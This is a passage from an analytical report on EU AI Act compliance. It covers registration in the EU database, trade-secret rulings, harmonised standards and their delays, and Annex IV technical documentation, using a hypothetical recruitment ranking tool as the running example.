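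The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The European Parliament and Council did not postpone that date in their amendments, but they did delay until December 2027 the rules that classify recruitment systems as high-risk. Since the right depends on that classification, an applicant rejected before then would probably struggle to use it.

### The public

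Articles 49 and 71 create an EU database of high-risk systems, and the public can consult most of it. Annex VIII lists what providers must enter. For the ranking tool, the entry would contain the software company's details, the tool's name and intended purpose, the countries where it is available, and a basic description of its input data and operating logic. The entry would also include the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider takes responsibility for compliance.

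The provider must also upload its instructions for use. Providers write these for deployers under Article 13, but for most uses in Annex III the database also makes them available to applicants, journalists and competitors. This may tempt a provider to write them cautiously, since rivals' sales teams could read a frank list of weaknesses.

The database is less helpful for finding out where a system is in use. Public authorities must register as deployers and enter summaries of their assessments of the system's impact on fundamental rights and, where applicable, on data protection. Private companies generally do not have to register their use, so a job seeker could read about the ranking tool in detail without learning that the supermarket chain had bought it.

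Disclosure is also more limited in some sensitive areas. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are registered in a restricted section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Under Article 49, even that section omits the description of each system's data and logic. Critical infrastructure systems are registered at national level instead.

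If a system has a use listed in Annex III but its provider considers it not high-risk under an exemption in Article 6, the provider must still register it in the database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this registration. The Parliament and the Council kept it but removed two items from the form. One was the list of countries where the system is available. The other, in the older text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, was a "short summary of the grounds" on which the provider considered the system not to be high-risk.

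Providers must still register their contact details, the system's name, status and intended purpose, and the condition they rely on, such as "preparatory task". In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council describe the change as a proportionate simplification. They add that registration is still crucial for public accountability, that providers must document their full assessment before sale, and that authorities can request it.

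This preserves most of the value for authorities but much less for everyone else. Suppose the software company wrongly claims the exemption for preparatory tasks. If it describes the purpose as "ranking job applicants", an informed reader can see the problem, since this involves profiling, which the exemption never covers. If it writes "supporting recruiters in organising applications", the entry looks plausible, and it no longer includes the summary in which the company would have had to justify its claim. Dropping the summary saves companies little work, since they still have to write the assessment it would have condensed.

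### Trade secrets

Companies often have legitimate reasons to keep parts of a system secret. A competitor who obtained the ranking tool's source code and training data could copy years of work, and applicants who knew exactly how it weighted each phrase could tailor their CVs to score well. But a company can also use secrecy to avoid awkward questions. Two judgments from 2025, one on a private company's use of personal data and the other on a public body's use of software, show how courts have dealt with this conflict.

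*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how the assessment worked. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide meaningful information about the logic involved, but the company invoked trade secrecy, and a court in Vienna referred the dispute to the EU Court of Justice.

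On 27 February 2025 the Court held that the GDPR entitles people to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach a particular result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be sufficient.

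A company that considers the information protected must submit it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The company is therefore not the only judge of its own claim to secrecy, but disclosure is not guaranteed, and the person may have to rely on an authority's examination of material they never see. The ruling concerns the GDPR's right of access for automated decisions, so it might not help an applicant whom a recruiter rejected after careful consideration.

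The Spanish case concerned BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the program's source code. The government refused, and lower courts upheld the refusal, citing intellectual property and the risk that publication would expose security weaknesses.

The Spanish Supreme Court overturned those rulings in September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio access to the code. It reasoned that access to public information is especially important when authorities use software to decide on people's social rights, and that intellectual property does not automatically outweigh that interest. The Court also found the security risk insufficient reason to refuse access, observing that outside scrutiny can also make software safer.

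The judgment is a strong precedent for programs like BOSCO, but three features of the case limit its reach. First, Civio relied on Spain's law on access to public information, which would not apply to a private supermarket. Second, the state commissioned the program to administer a public benefit, so the commercial argument for secrecy was weaker than it would be for a product licensed to hundreds of employers. Third, BOSCO applied eligibility rules set out in legislation. An expert can compare such code with the law line by line, which is rarely possible with a machine learning system.

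The two cases suggest that a person seeking an explanation does not always need the code, and that a public body cannot keep its code secret merely by citing intellectual property or security. Neither judgment gives rejected job applicants a general right to inspect a private company's software. The *Dun & Bradstreet* approach would be more useful to them, because the chain could explain that two more years of warehouse experience would have raised a score from 41 to 55, without revealing the rest of the model.

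### What each audience could verify

By the time the ranking tool goes on sale in January 2028, the disclosures would look roughly like this.

| Audience | What it would receive | A practical use |
|---|---|---|
| The supermarket chain | Instructions for use, with test results, limitations and oversight measures | Deciding whether the tool suits warehouse jobs |
| Applicants | A notice that the chain uses AI and, on request, an explanation of a decision | Correcting a mistake or contesting a rejection |
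| The chain's staff and their representatives | Advance notice if the chain uses the tool on employees | Raising objections before the tool affects promotions |
| The public | The database entry, including the instructions and declaration of conformity | Comparing the company's claims with those of its rivals |

Suppose the instructions include the company's claim about how often qualified applicants over 50 reach the first 30 places. The chain reads it before buying, and a journalist finds it in the database. Neither can tell from the document which applicants the company counted as qualified, whether it ran the test properly, or whether it tested the version it sells. They can't rely on the declaration of conformity to find out, because the company wrote that too.

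The chain is in the best position to investigate because it holds real applications and can count how many older applicants to its own shops rank in the first 30. A poor result would be a reason to confront the supplier, but the chain would need the supplier's records to find out whether the original test was wrong or the chain's applicants differ from those in the test.

Applicants have the fewest means of checking an explanation. Someone who learns that two more years of warehouse experience would have meant 55 points can judge whether the reason sounds sensible and whether the tool got the facts of the CV right. Checking whether the explanation is true would require changing the CV and running it through the same version of the tool, and no disclosure under the Act lets an applicant do that.

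## The criteria an auditor checks against

An auditor with full access to the ranking tool could test it with a changed CV, which a rejected applicant cannot do. The result would count against the software company only if it fell short of a criterion, and the criterion has to be precise enough for a bad tool to fail. "The tool scores applicants appropriately" is too vague, because the company can defend almost any result as appropriate and an auditor who disagrees can offer only a different opinion.

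### Turning a legal phrase into a checkable clause

The AI Act contains many vague phrases. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace how it functioned to a degree "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". The legislators had a good reason to be vague, because the same article covers tools that rank job applicants, mark exams and help run power grids, and these need very different records. But before anyone can audit a log, someone has to decide which events it must contain and how an auditor should check for them.

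The table below gives four ways to word the requirement for the ranking tool. The first paraphrases the Act and the others are invented.

| Requirement | Could the company fail? |
|---|---|
| Traceability is appropriate to the tool's purpose | Only if the auditor's idea of "appropriate" prevails over the company's |
| The tool logs relevant events | Hardly, because the company decides which events are relevant |
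| For every score, the tool records the application number, the tool's version, the time and the score | Yes, if any score lacks one of these entries |
| An auditor picks 50 scores at random from the past six months, and the company produces all four entries for each within five working days | Yes, and a second auditor could repeat the check |

Even with the last wording, whoever writes the clause has to decide how many missing records matter and choose the sample size accordingly. If 1% of the records were missing, a random sample of 50 would include none of the gaps about 60% of the time, and the company would usually pass. If 10% were missing, almost every sample would include at least one gap.

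A clause can also be precise and still leave out something an auditor needs. None of the four wordings requires the company to keep the application itself, so even if the company met the strictest one, an auditor could not rerun the 58-year-old's application with a different date of birth.

A standard that covers every sector can seldom set a single numerical target. It can instead require each provider to choose a target, justify it and meet it. An auditor can then check, for example, whether a software company met its own target for older applicants, but a company that chooses an easy target will pass. The requirement therefore works only if the justification must also meet some test.

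The Commission examines drafts for these weaknesses before it cites a standard. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions, the European Commission describes a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Among other things, it looks for the following:

- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way.
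- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, rather than the company that makes it or the company's competence and resources.
- The standard is coherent with EU law and avoids interpreting it.

The point about reproducible tests nearly defines a good audit criterion. The ban on interpretation is harder to follow, because anyone who turns "appropriate" into a list of log entries has interpreted it to some extent. The preference for product requirements is also hard to reconcile with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, because quality management concerns how a company works.

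In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to every draft standard for the Act. They found problems mainly with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and the standards' structure and scope. CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the finished standards two months later.

### What the Commission asked for and what exists

The Commission made its first request in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. In June 2025, a Commission decision replaced it with a request that is based on the final text and covers only high-risk systems. The new request includes Articles 12 and 13, the main articles for an auditor checking record-keeping and transparency. For record-keeping, CEN and CENELEC have to specify automatic logging that makes a system's operation traceable and lets people monitor it. For transparency, they have to specify how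 a provider designs a system so that deployers can interpret its output, and what belongs in the instructions for use.

The Commission left the technical solutions to CEN and CENELEC. It considers itself responsible for checking that a standard matches the law, but says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of one that does. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society to take part.

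The main standards appear below, each with the article it supports. The list of drafts comes largely from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website on standards and quality.

| Standard | Article | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | 17 | Cited in the *Official Journal*, 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | 9 | Submitted for public enquiry, May 2026 |
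| prEN 18229-1, logging | 12 | Submitted for public enquiry, 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2, transparency | 13 | Not yet published as a standard |
| prEN 18229-3, human oversight | 14 | Not yet published as a standard |
| prEN 18281, accuracy of computer vision | 15 | Not yet published as a standard |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | 15 | Not yet published as a standard |
| prEN 18283, bias | 10 | Not yet published as a standard |
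| Conformity assessment | 43 | Not yet published as a standard |

In a public enquiry, national standards bodies vote on a draft, and anyone with an interest can send comments through them. The risk management draft went out as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The enquiry for the logging draft, CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), was due on 12 February 2025 according to its catalogue entry, but CEN submitted the draft more than fifteen months later.

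EN 18286 was still the only finished standard on the European Parliament's timeline in late October 2026. Its progress gives some idea of how long the others may need. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. National bodies had those twelve weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations, such as trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment. The formal vote closed in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, as Digital Policy Alert records, and the Commission cited it three months later.

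This took eleven and a half months from the start of the enquiry to citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the logging standard in mid-May 2027, six to seven months before the rules begin to apply to recruitment tools. The software company has to build its logging well before then, so it will probably work from a draft and correct the details later.

Some of the committee's other documents are not audit criteria, though they might look like them. For example, the committee is preparing a report, CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, to explain how the standards relate to each other and to the law. The report will contain no requirements for an auditor to check against. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models by October 2026. It refers companies to a code of practice instead, but following the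 code does not give them the presumption of conformity.

### Two missed deadlines and a faster procedure

The first request gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, until April 2025. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The joint committee had a head start because it had existed since June 2021, but it was also waiting for legislators to settle the text of the Act. When it missed the deadline, the Commission moved it to August 2025 in a request issued only in June. The new date was hardly realistic given what the Commission's own officials had found in the drafts that February, and the committee missed it too.

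The two organisations then changed their procedures. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request, as the trade union confederation's newsletter, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), reports. In mid-October the boards adopted what they called an exceptional package, with the aim of having the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. It had two main parts:

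1. A small group of experts who were already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups responsible for those drafts would then receive them "for information and final comments".
2. If a draft did well in its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the formal vote that normally follows.

CEN and CENELEC defend the package in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* as a temporary way to balance speed against inclusiveness and consensus. They say they consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests. The public enquiry stays open to everyone, so outsiders can still object to what the small group writes. The Commission also promised to assess every requested standard before its enquiry, according to a later issue of ETUC's newsletter.

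There were few good alternatives. The Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage and might issue guidance instead. Without standards, each auditor would have to decide whether a company had interpreted the Act's general phrases correctly.

The first objection to the package is that the experts who are "already active", and so get to write the standards, tend to be those whose employers can pay for months of meetings. A trade union or an equality body may be able to comment on a finished draft, but by then the drafters have chosen the structure and most of the wording, and a few weeks of comments rarely change either. CEN and CENELEC also did not name the six drafts in their announcement, which makes it harder for outsiders to know which standards to watch.

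Skipping the vote is more worrying because CEN and CENELEC say they will leave the comments for the next version of the standard, which the committee will start work on right after publication. For example, an equality body might notice during the enquiry that the logging standard does not require the company to keep the application itself. If the draft wins enough votes anyway, CEN and CENELEC could publish it with the gap, which may take years to correct. The Commission might still refuse to cite the standard, but if it does cite it, an authority that wants the missing records has to show why the law requires more than the standard does.

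The drafting group seems a reasonable response to the delay, provided that objections in the enquiry can still change the text. The option to publish first and deal with the comments later is harder to defend for standards that affect people's rights. It would be better to resolve at least the comments that identify a missing legal requirement before publication. EN 18286 went through a formal vote, so its citation is no evidence of how well the shorter route works.

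### Preparing with unfinished standards

Companies began preparing long before the standards were settled. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the French model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They asked how companies, particularly startups and other small firms, were dealing with the planned standards. The paper calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act.

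The interviews are useful evidence about preparation, but they date from before the first deadline, when no company could yet have followed a finished standard. They cannot show whether the clauses work in practice. The researchers also chose organisations they describe as leading. A company like Helsing can follow several drafts at once, so a firm with ten employees probably faces greater difficulties than most of the organisations in the sample.

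According to an article on the AI Standards Hub, getting a clear picture of the drafts once required insider access to committee meetings, or piecing together fragments of minutes and work programmes. Its author built a free website that tracks the standards and their target dates. Tracking them became easier once CEN and CENELEC began releasing drafts for public comment. The software company can therefore at least plan, although a target date that has already moved twice deserves some scepticism.

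### Private standards with legal effects

Private organisations write harmonised standards and companies need not follow them, but two judgments of the EU Court of Justice have brought these standards much closer to law.

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over stone aggregate that had damaged a building, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published a reference to it, so the Court can interpret it. It added that the Commission must subject the drafting to "detailed monitoring" and check the result. Afterwards the Commission moved these references from the notices section of the *Official Journal* to the legislation section and tightened its own review.

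Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. A lawyer for a rejected job applicant can now ask the Commission for EN 18286 on the same grounds.

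Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, thinks the same principles should apply while experts are still writing. In questions reproduced in the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it objected that the process had no minutes, no list of participants and extensive confidentiality rules. In July 2025 it took its complaint to the Ombudsman. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

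1. Cited harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court held in *James Elliott*.
2. EU law has to satisfy the principles of openness and transparency, which the Court applied to standards in *Public.Resource.Org*.
3. The Commission requests, monitors and approves these standards, so it shares responsibility for how experts write them.
4. The Commission should therefore make sure that the process is open and that no interest dominates it.

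The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also wanted consultants to name their clients, and a better balance between companies and the rest of society.

The Commission agreed that it has to monitor the process, and pointed to the seven officials it has registered as observers in the committee. It rejected most of the rest. A draft has no legal effect until the Commission cites it, so in its view the ruling on finished standards does not cover drafts, let alone minutes. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that it did not hold the minutes or the affiliations. It also named two other safeguards, the public enquiry and the right of the Parliament and member states to object formally to a standard after citation.

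The Commission's reading of the second judgment is correct but incomplete. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho made a similar distinction in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Unlike the Commission, she concluded that the public interest in seeing agendas, minutes and lists of participants remained an open question, because the Court had taken no position on them.

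The two sides also disagree about who is represented on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory says a few large companies dominate it. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together make up more than half of the committee's experts. It also considers a strong industry role reasonable, since the work needs technical knowledge and companies are the main users of the standards.

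Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login, and the membership list there shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The combined figure is also hard to interpret, since "independent" experts may include consultants with industry clients, and a headcount does not show who writes the text. The Commission's claim about balance may well be true, but the people it is meant to reassure cannot check it, which is also the weakness of the software company's claim about older applicants.

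Publishing committee members' affiliations would help, and the Commission's reasons against it are not very strong. Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their expertise. This is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but engineers can still take part if their employers are made public. The argument for keeping minutes confidential is better, because experts may speak more freely, and perhaps admit more problems with their own products, if nobody can attribute their remarks to their companies.

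Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the summary of her decision in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. She also encouraged it to use its existing means to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made other suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

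The Ombudsman did not uphold Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the Commission had broken the rules of good administration, but she gave some support for changing the process. The Commission does not have to follow her suggestions.

### Access to the text and to the committee

For finished standards, money is the main obstacle to access. The members of CEN and CENELEC sell standards, and free copies would reduce their sales income. In *CEN and CENELEC's response to the Single Market Strategy* (2025), the two organisations accept the idea of letting people read harmonised standards free of charge but want to preserve their copyright. Such access could work for a job applicant or journalist who only needs to read a few clauses, but it may be less convenient for an auditor who wants to copy clauses into a checklist or report.

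Taking part in standards work costs more than reading the standards. The EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to the four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and this covers standards work in all fields, not only AI. Some of them have real influence. Small Business Standards, for example, chairs the working group that handles risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But the Commission acknowledges that these organisations struggle with the length and cost of the process.

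The European Disability Forum considers the arrangement wrong in principle. According to hearing notes from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC, 2026), the Forum's deputy director argued that the EU should not outsource harmonised standards at all, and that an accountable body with balanced representation should write them, as the US Access Board does for accessibility. That would make it much clearer whom to hold responsible for a bad criterion. But a public body would still need engineers who know how AI systems fail, and many of them work for the companies it would regulate. In its own opinion, *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the Committee is more moderate and asks for easier public access and clearer governance of technical committees.

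In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation law to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines, and let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, writes that the revision came about partly because of uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and problems with access to them, and that the proposal adds requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Small-business groups welcomed the proposal's aims in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026) but asked for stronger representation.

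The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, so it will probably come too late to change how experts write the first AI standards. If the interim results do eventually count, auditors will have to be especially careful about which version they check against. A company that satisfies every clause of a May 2026 draft might fail the standard that CEN and CENELEC publish a year later, even if its tool hasn't changed.

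## Technical documentation as evidence

Once auditors know the criteria, they usually look for evidence first in the provider's technical documentation, which describes how the company built and tested the system and how it plans to keep it under control. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11*, the provider must make this documentation clear and comprehensive enough for authorities and notified bodies to assess compliance. The article mentions no other readers, so the supermarket chain would have to negotiate for a copy.

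The company writes the file and has an incentive to present its tool favourably. An auditor can still use its statements if they are specific enough to be proved false and the file contains the records needed to test them.

### What Annex IV lets a reader check

The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which the legislators left unchanged in 2026. It has nine points.

| Point | What the file must contain | A claim about the ranking tool that a reader could check |
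|---|---|---|
| 1 | General description, including purpose and version | The file describes the version on sale |
| 2 | Components and development, including data and tests | The company tested the tool for discrimination |
| 3 | Capabilities, limits, foreseeable risks, human oversight and input data | The tool is about as accurate for women as for men |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Agreement with recruiters is a sensible measure of accuracy |
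| 5 | The risk management system | The company considered parents returning to work |
| 6 | Relevant changes over the system's life | Nobody has retrained the tool since the last test |
| 7 | Harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead | The company followed EN 18286 in full |
| 8 | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | The company took responsibility for this system |
| 9 | The system for monitoring performance after sale | The company would notice a fall in accuracy |

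Point 1 establishes exactly what the auditor is auditing. The version number links the file to the product. A description of connected software might reveal that the chain's personnel system passes dates of birth to the tool. The list of software versions shows whether the company has missed an update. The forms in which the company sells the tool show whether the chain runs its own copy or sends applications to the company's servers. An auditor can use the hardware description to reproduce test conditions. The interface description shows whether recruiters see a warning next to an unreliable score, and the instructions for use should match the ones the chain received. Only the photographs are irrelevant here, since Annex IV requires them for AI inside physical products.

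Point 2 contains most of the evidence about how the company built the tool.

| Item | Subject | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | Development steps, including the use of other firms' pre-trained systems | Which parts the company built itself |
| 2(b) | General logic, assumptions, what the system optimises for, trade-offs | Whether the tool looks for good workers or imitates past recruiters |
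| 2(c) | Architecture and computing resources | Which component produces the score |
| 2(d) | Training data: origin, selection, labelling, cleaning | Which employers' hiring records the tool learned from |
| 2(e) | Assessment of human oversight measures | Whether recruiters can interpret a score well enough to overrule it |
| 2(f) | Changes the provider planned in advance | Whether an update was part of the original assessment |
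| 2(g) | Test procedures, data, metrics, logs and signed reports | Whether a claimed result came from a real test |
| 2(h) | Cybersecurity measures | Whether the company protected the tool against tampering |

The *Technical documentation guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, explains how to fill in each item of the documentation. AESIA developed it with companies in a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out compliance under official guidance. The advice is not binding, but it is usefully concrete. For example, AESIA wants providers to explain what the labels in their data mean, because a column headed "AGE" in medical records could be the patient's age or the age at which the patient fell ill. Similarly, a column headed "hired" in hiring data might mean that the employer made an offer or that the person started work.

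AESIA also asks providers to explain why they deleted any outliers from their data and to keep a sample of the deleted records. Suppose the software company removed every CV with a career gap of more than five years because they looked like errors. The remaining data would look tidy, and only the deleted records would show that the tool had been trained on almost no CVs from people returning from long periods of care.

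AESIA illustrates trade-offs with a system that decides who receives public aid. Its developers accept slightly more wrong approvals to reduce the risk of refusing a family that qualifies, and they record the choice and its consequences. An auditor may disagree with the choice but can see from the record that it was deliberate.

In places, AESIA asks for more than the Act requires. Annex IV requires the provider's name, for example, but AESIA also asks for the roles and qualifications of the people who worked on the system. These details might help an auditor decide whom to interview, but a company that omits them has not obviously broken the Act.

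The remaining points vary in value. Point 4 requires the company to justify its choice of metric, so an auditor can challenge that choice if accuracy only means agreement with recruiters. Point 7 lets the company list the harmonised standards it applied, but while most of these remain unfinished, it will have to describe its own solutions in detail. That is more work for everyone, though the description may be more informative than a list of standards. Point 8 adds no evidence about the tool, since the declaration is the claim that the rest of the file should support.

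The plan for monitoring the tool after sale, under point 9, may be finished late because the European Parliament and Council gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for it. That is three months before the rules apply to recruitment systems.

The technical documentation should contain more about discrimination than the instructions for use. Annex IV requires it to report accuracy by group and tests of "potentially discriminatory impacts". This requirement lacks the "when appropriate" that qualifies the instructions for use, although everything listed in the annex applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system". A company would therefore find it harder to justify leaving these results out of the documentation than out of the instructions.

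### Keeping the file for ten years

*Article 18*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The same applies to its quality management documents, its declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies. For the ranking tool, which goes on sale in January 2028, the period ends in January 2038.

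Technical documentation has to be kept for ten years, which is a long time for a software company. AESIA describes a start-up that keeps the documentation for its employee promotion tool in a wiki, with backups in the cloud, and deposits the access details for the backups with a notary. The backups then remain accessible even if the only person with the password leaves the company. Each member state has to decide how authorities will retain access to the documents if a company goes bankrupt.

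Article 18 was clearly written for products that stay the same after sale, and it doesn't mention new versions of software. Read literally, it would let the company discard the whole file in January 2038, even if the chain had used version 9 to reject someone the month before. A careful company would count ten years from the release of each version.

The list of documents also omits the test data and the old versions of the tool, both of which an auditor may want. Annex IV requires test logs, test reports and a description of the data, but not the 12,000 applications themselves. An auditor in 2034 could therefore read that the company ran a test in 2027 but be unable to repeat it.

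For some claims, the law requires the company to delete the data. The European Parliament and Council allow providers to use specially protected personal data, such as information on ethnic origin or health, to detect and correct bias when other data would not be enough. The provider must delete this data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects applicants from having sensitive details stored for a decade, but later auditors have to rely on the report. Sex is not one of the specially protected categories in EU data protection law, so a claim about women and men is easier to recheck, although the ordinary limits on storing personal data still apply.

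### The simplified form for smaller companies

Small and medium-sized companies may simplify the information they provide under Annex IV. In 2026 the legislators extended this option to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business but face similar administrative difficulties. The Commission must design a form for the simplified information. Companies that choose this option must use the form, and notified bodies must accept it.

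The simplification affects only how a company presents the information, so all nine points remain. The file's value as evidence will depend largely on the form's questions. A ticked box beside "Have you tested for discriminatory impacts?" gives an auditor a claim and nothing in the file to check it against. Fields for the version tested, the date, the data, the result and the name of the person responsible would add only a few lines and give the auditor details to check. The Commission could save small companies far more work by cutting long descriptions of architecture than by cutting these fields.

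### What EN 18286 adds

Annex IV specifies what belongs in the technical documentation but not how a company should keep it accurate. A developer may, for example, replace a component and forget to update the documentation. Preventing this is part of quality management, the subject of EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life.

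CEN-CENELEC's public draft of October 2025 defines "documented information" as information that an organisation controls and maintains, which can include evidence of compliance and of results. Control distinguishes a record from a document that is merely stored on someone's laptop. If a software company controls its test reports properly, an auditor can find out which report is current, who changed it and what it said before.

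Separate clauses of the draft deal with responsibilities, product documentation, suppliers and changes to AI systems. AESIA gives an example of a good change record. In it, an insurer and a bank complain that the employee promotion tool is too slow, so its developers update some software libraries, reorganise the components to work in parallel and show the processing time on screen. They then write a change sheet that gives the date, the new version and the reason for the change, and lists the four parts of the technical documentation they had to revise: the list of libraries, the instructions for use, the component diagram and the test procedures. An auditor who finds a change with no such sheet knows where the technical documentation may be out of date.

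The draft also requires a record of how the provider decided to comply. For each of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, the provider chooses one or more of four approaches:

- harmonised standards cited in the *Official Journal*;
- common specifications adopted by the Commission;
- other standards;
- other technical specifications or solutions, including ones it developed itself.

The strategy must be available in documented form. If the software company designed its own logging method because the European standard was not ready, an auditor should be able to find that decision and ask whether the method is good enough.

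CEN-CENELEC distinguishes between verification, which confirms with objective evidence that a product meets specified requirements, and validation, which also considers whether those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. The company could verify that its tool passes a test on applications for office jobs, but that test would not validate the tool for the chain's use in hiring warehouse workers.

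Annex ZA, which relates the standard's clauses to the Act, determines how far the presumption of conformity reaches. CEN-CENELEC single out Article 17, on quality management. Under the draft, the provider must still choose a solution, such as another harmonised standard, for the requirements on the AI system itself in Articles 9 to 15. These cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider with an exemplary procedure for writing technical documentation could therefore still have to show that the resulting file satisfies Article 11.

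The 2026 amendment also lets all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises comply with parts of Article 17, on quality management, in a simplified way, an option previously open only to microenterprises. The Commission is to specify those parts in guidelines. Version control would be a poor candidate for simplification, because it costs little and nearly every other record depends on it.

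### Following one claim through the file

Suppose the software company claims that its tool places women among the first 30 applicants for a vacancy at no less than 0.9 times the rate for men. The company's file contains the following records.

| Link | Record | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Data description | Test set T7: 12,000 applications for 60 past vacancies at three retailers, 5,000 from women and 7,000 from men | Whose applications the company used |
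| Test plan | 6 September 2027: rank all applicants in T7, count the women and men in the first 30 places, pass at 0.9 or above | What the company decided to measure before it saw the result |
| Result | 20 September 2027: 720 women (14.4%) and 1,080 men (15.4%), a ratio of 0.93 | What happened in the test |
| System version | 3.2 | Which tool produced the result |
| Sign-off | The head of testing signed the report, and the product director approved version 3.2 for sale | Who is answerable for the test and the release |

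The chain closely resembles the test record that AESIA recommends, which consists of the date, the data version, the system version, the results and the signatures of those responsible.

An auditor can first check that the totals agree. Sixty vacancies with 30 places each make 1,800 places, which matches the 720 women and 1,080 men in the result. The auditor can then recount a few vacancies from the test log, compare the version in the report with the version on sale, and ask the head of testing how the company knew each applicant's sex. If the company guessed from first names, the data description should say so, because both men and women are called Andrea, and some of the 5,000 applicants counted as women may be men. The auditor cannot tell from the file alone whether a test of this size supports the claim, which is a statistical question.

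Without the version number, the report would no longer be evidence about the product. In September the company was working on three candidate models, one of which it later put on sale. The report would refer only to "the current model", and the head of testing no longer remembers which one that was. The data, plan, arithmetic and signature would still be in order, and 0.93 would probably be correct for one of the three models, but nobody could show that the tested model is the one the chain bought.

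The auditor could run the test again if the company had kept both T7 and the version on sale. This would produce new and perhaps better evidence, but it would not fix the old report. If the company has since overwritten the model, the auditor cannot repeat the test, and the claim about the tool that ranked applicants in January 2028 will remain unverified.

Without the data description, the auditor could not rule out that all the women in the test had applied for office jobs, where the tool works well. Without a dated plan, the company could have calculated the ratio for the first 10, 20, 30 and 50 places and reported whichever looked best. Without the log, the auditor could not recalculate the reported percentage. An unsigned report could still be accurate, but the auditor would not know whom to question about it or whether anyone with authority had read it before the sale.

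### When the tool contains another firm's model

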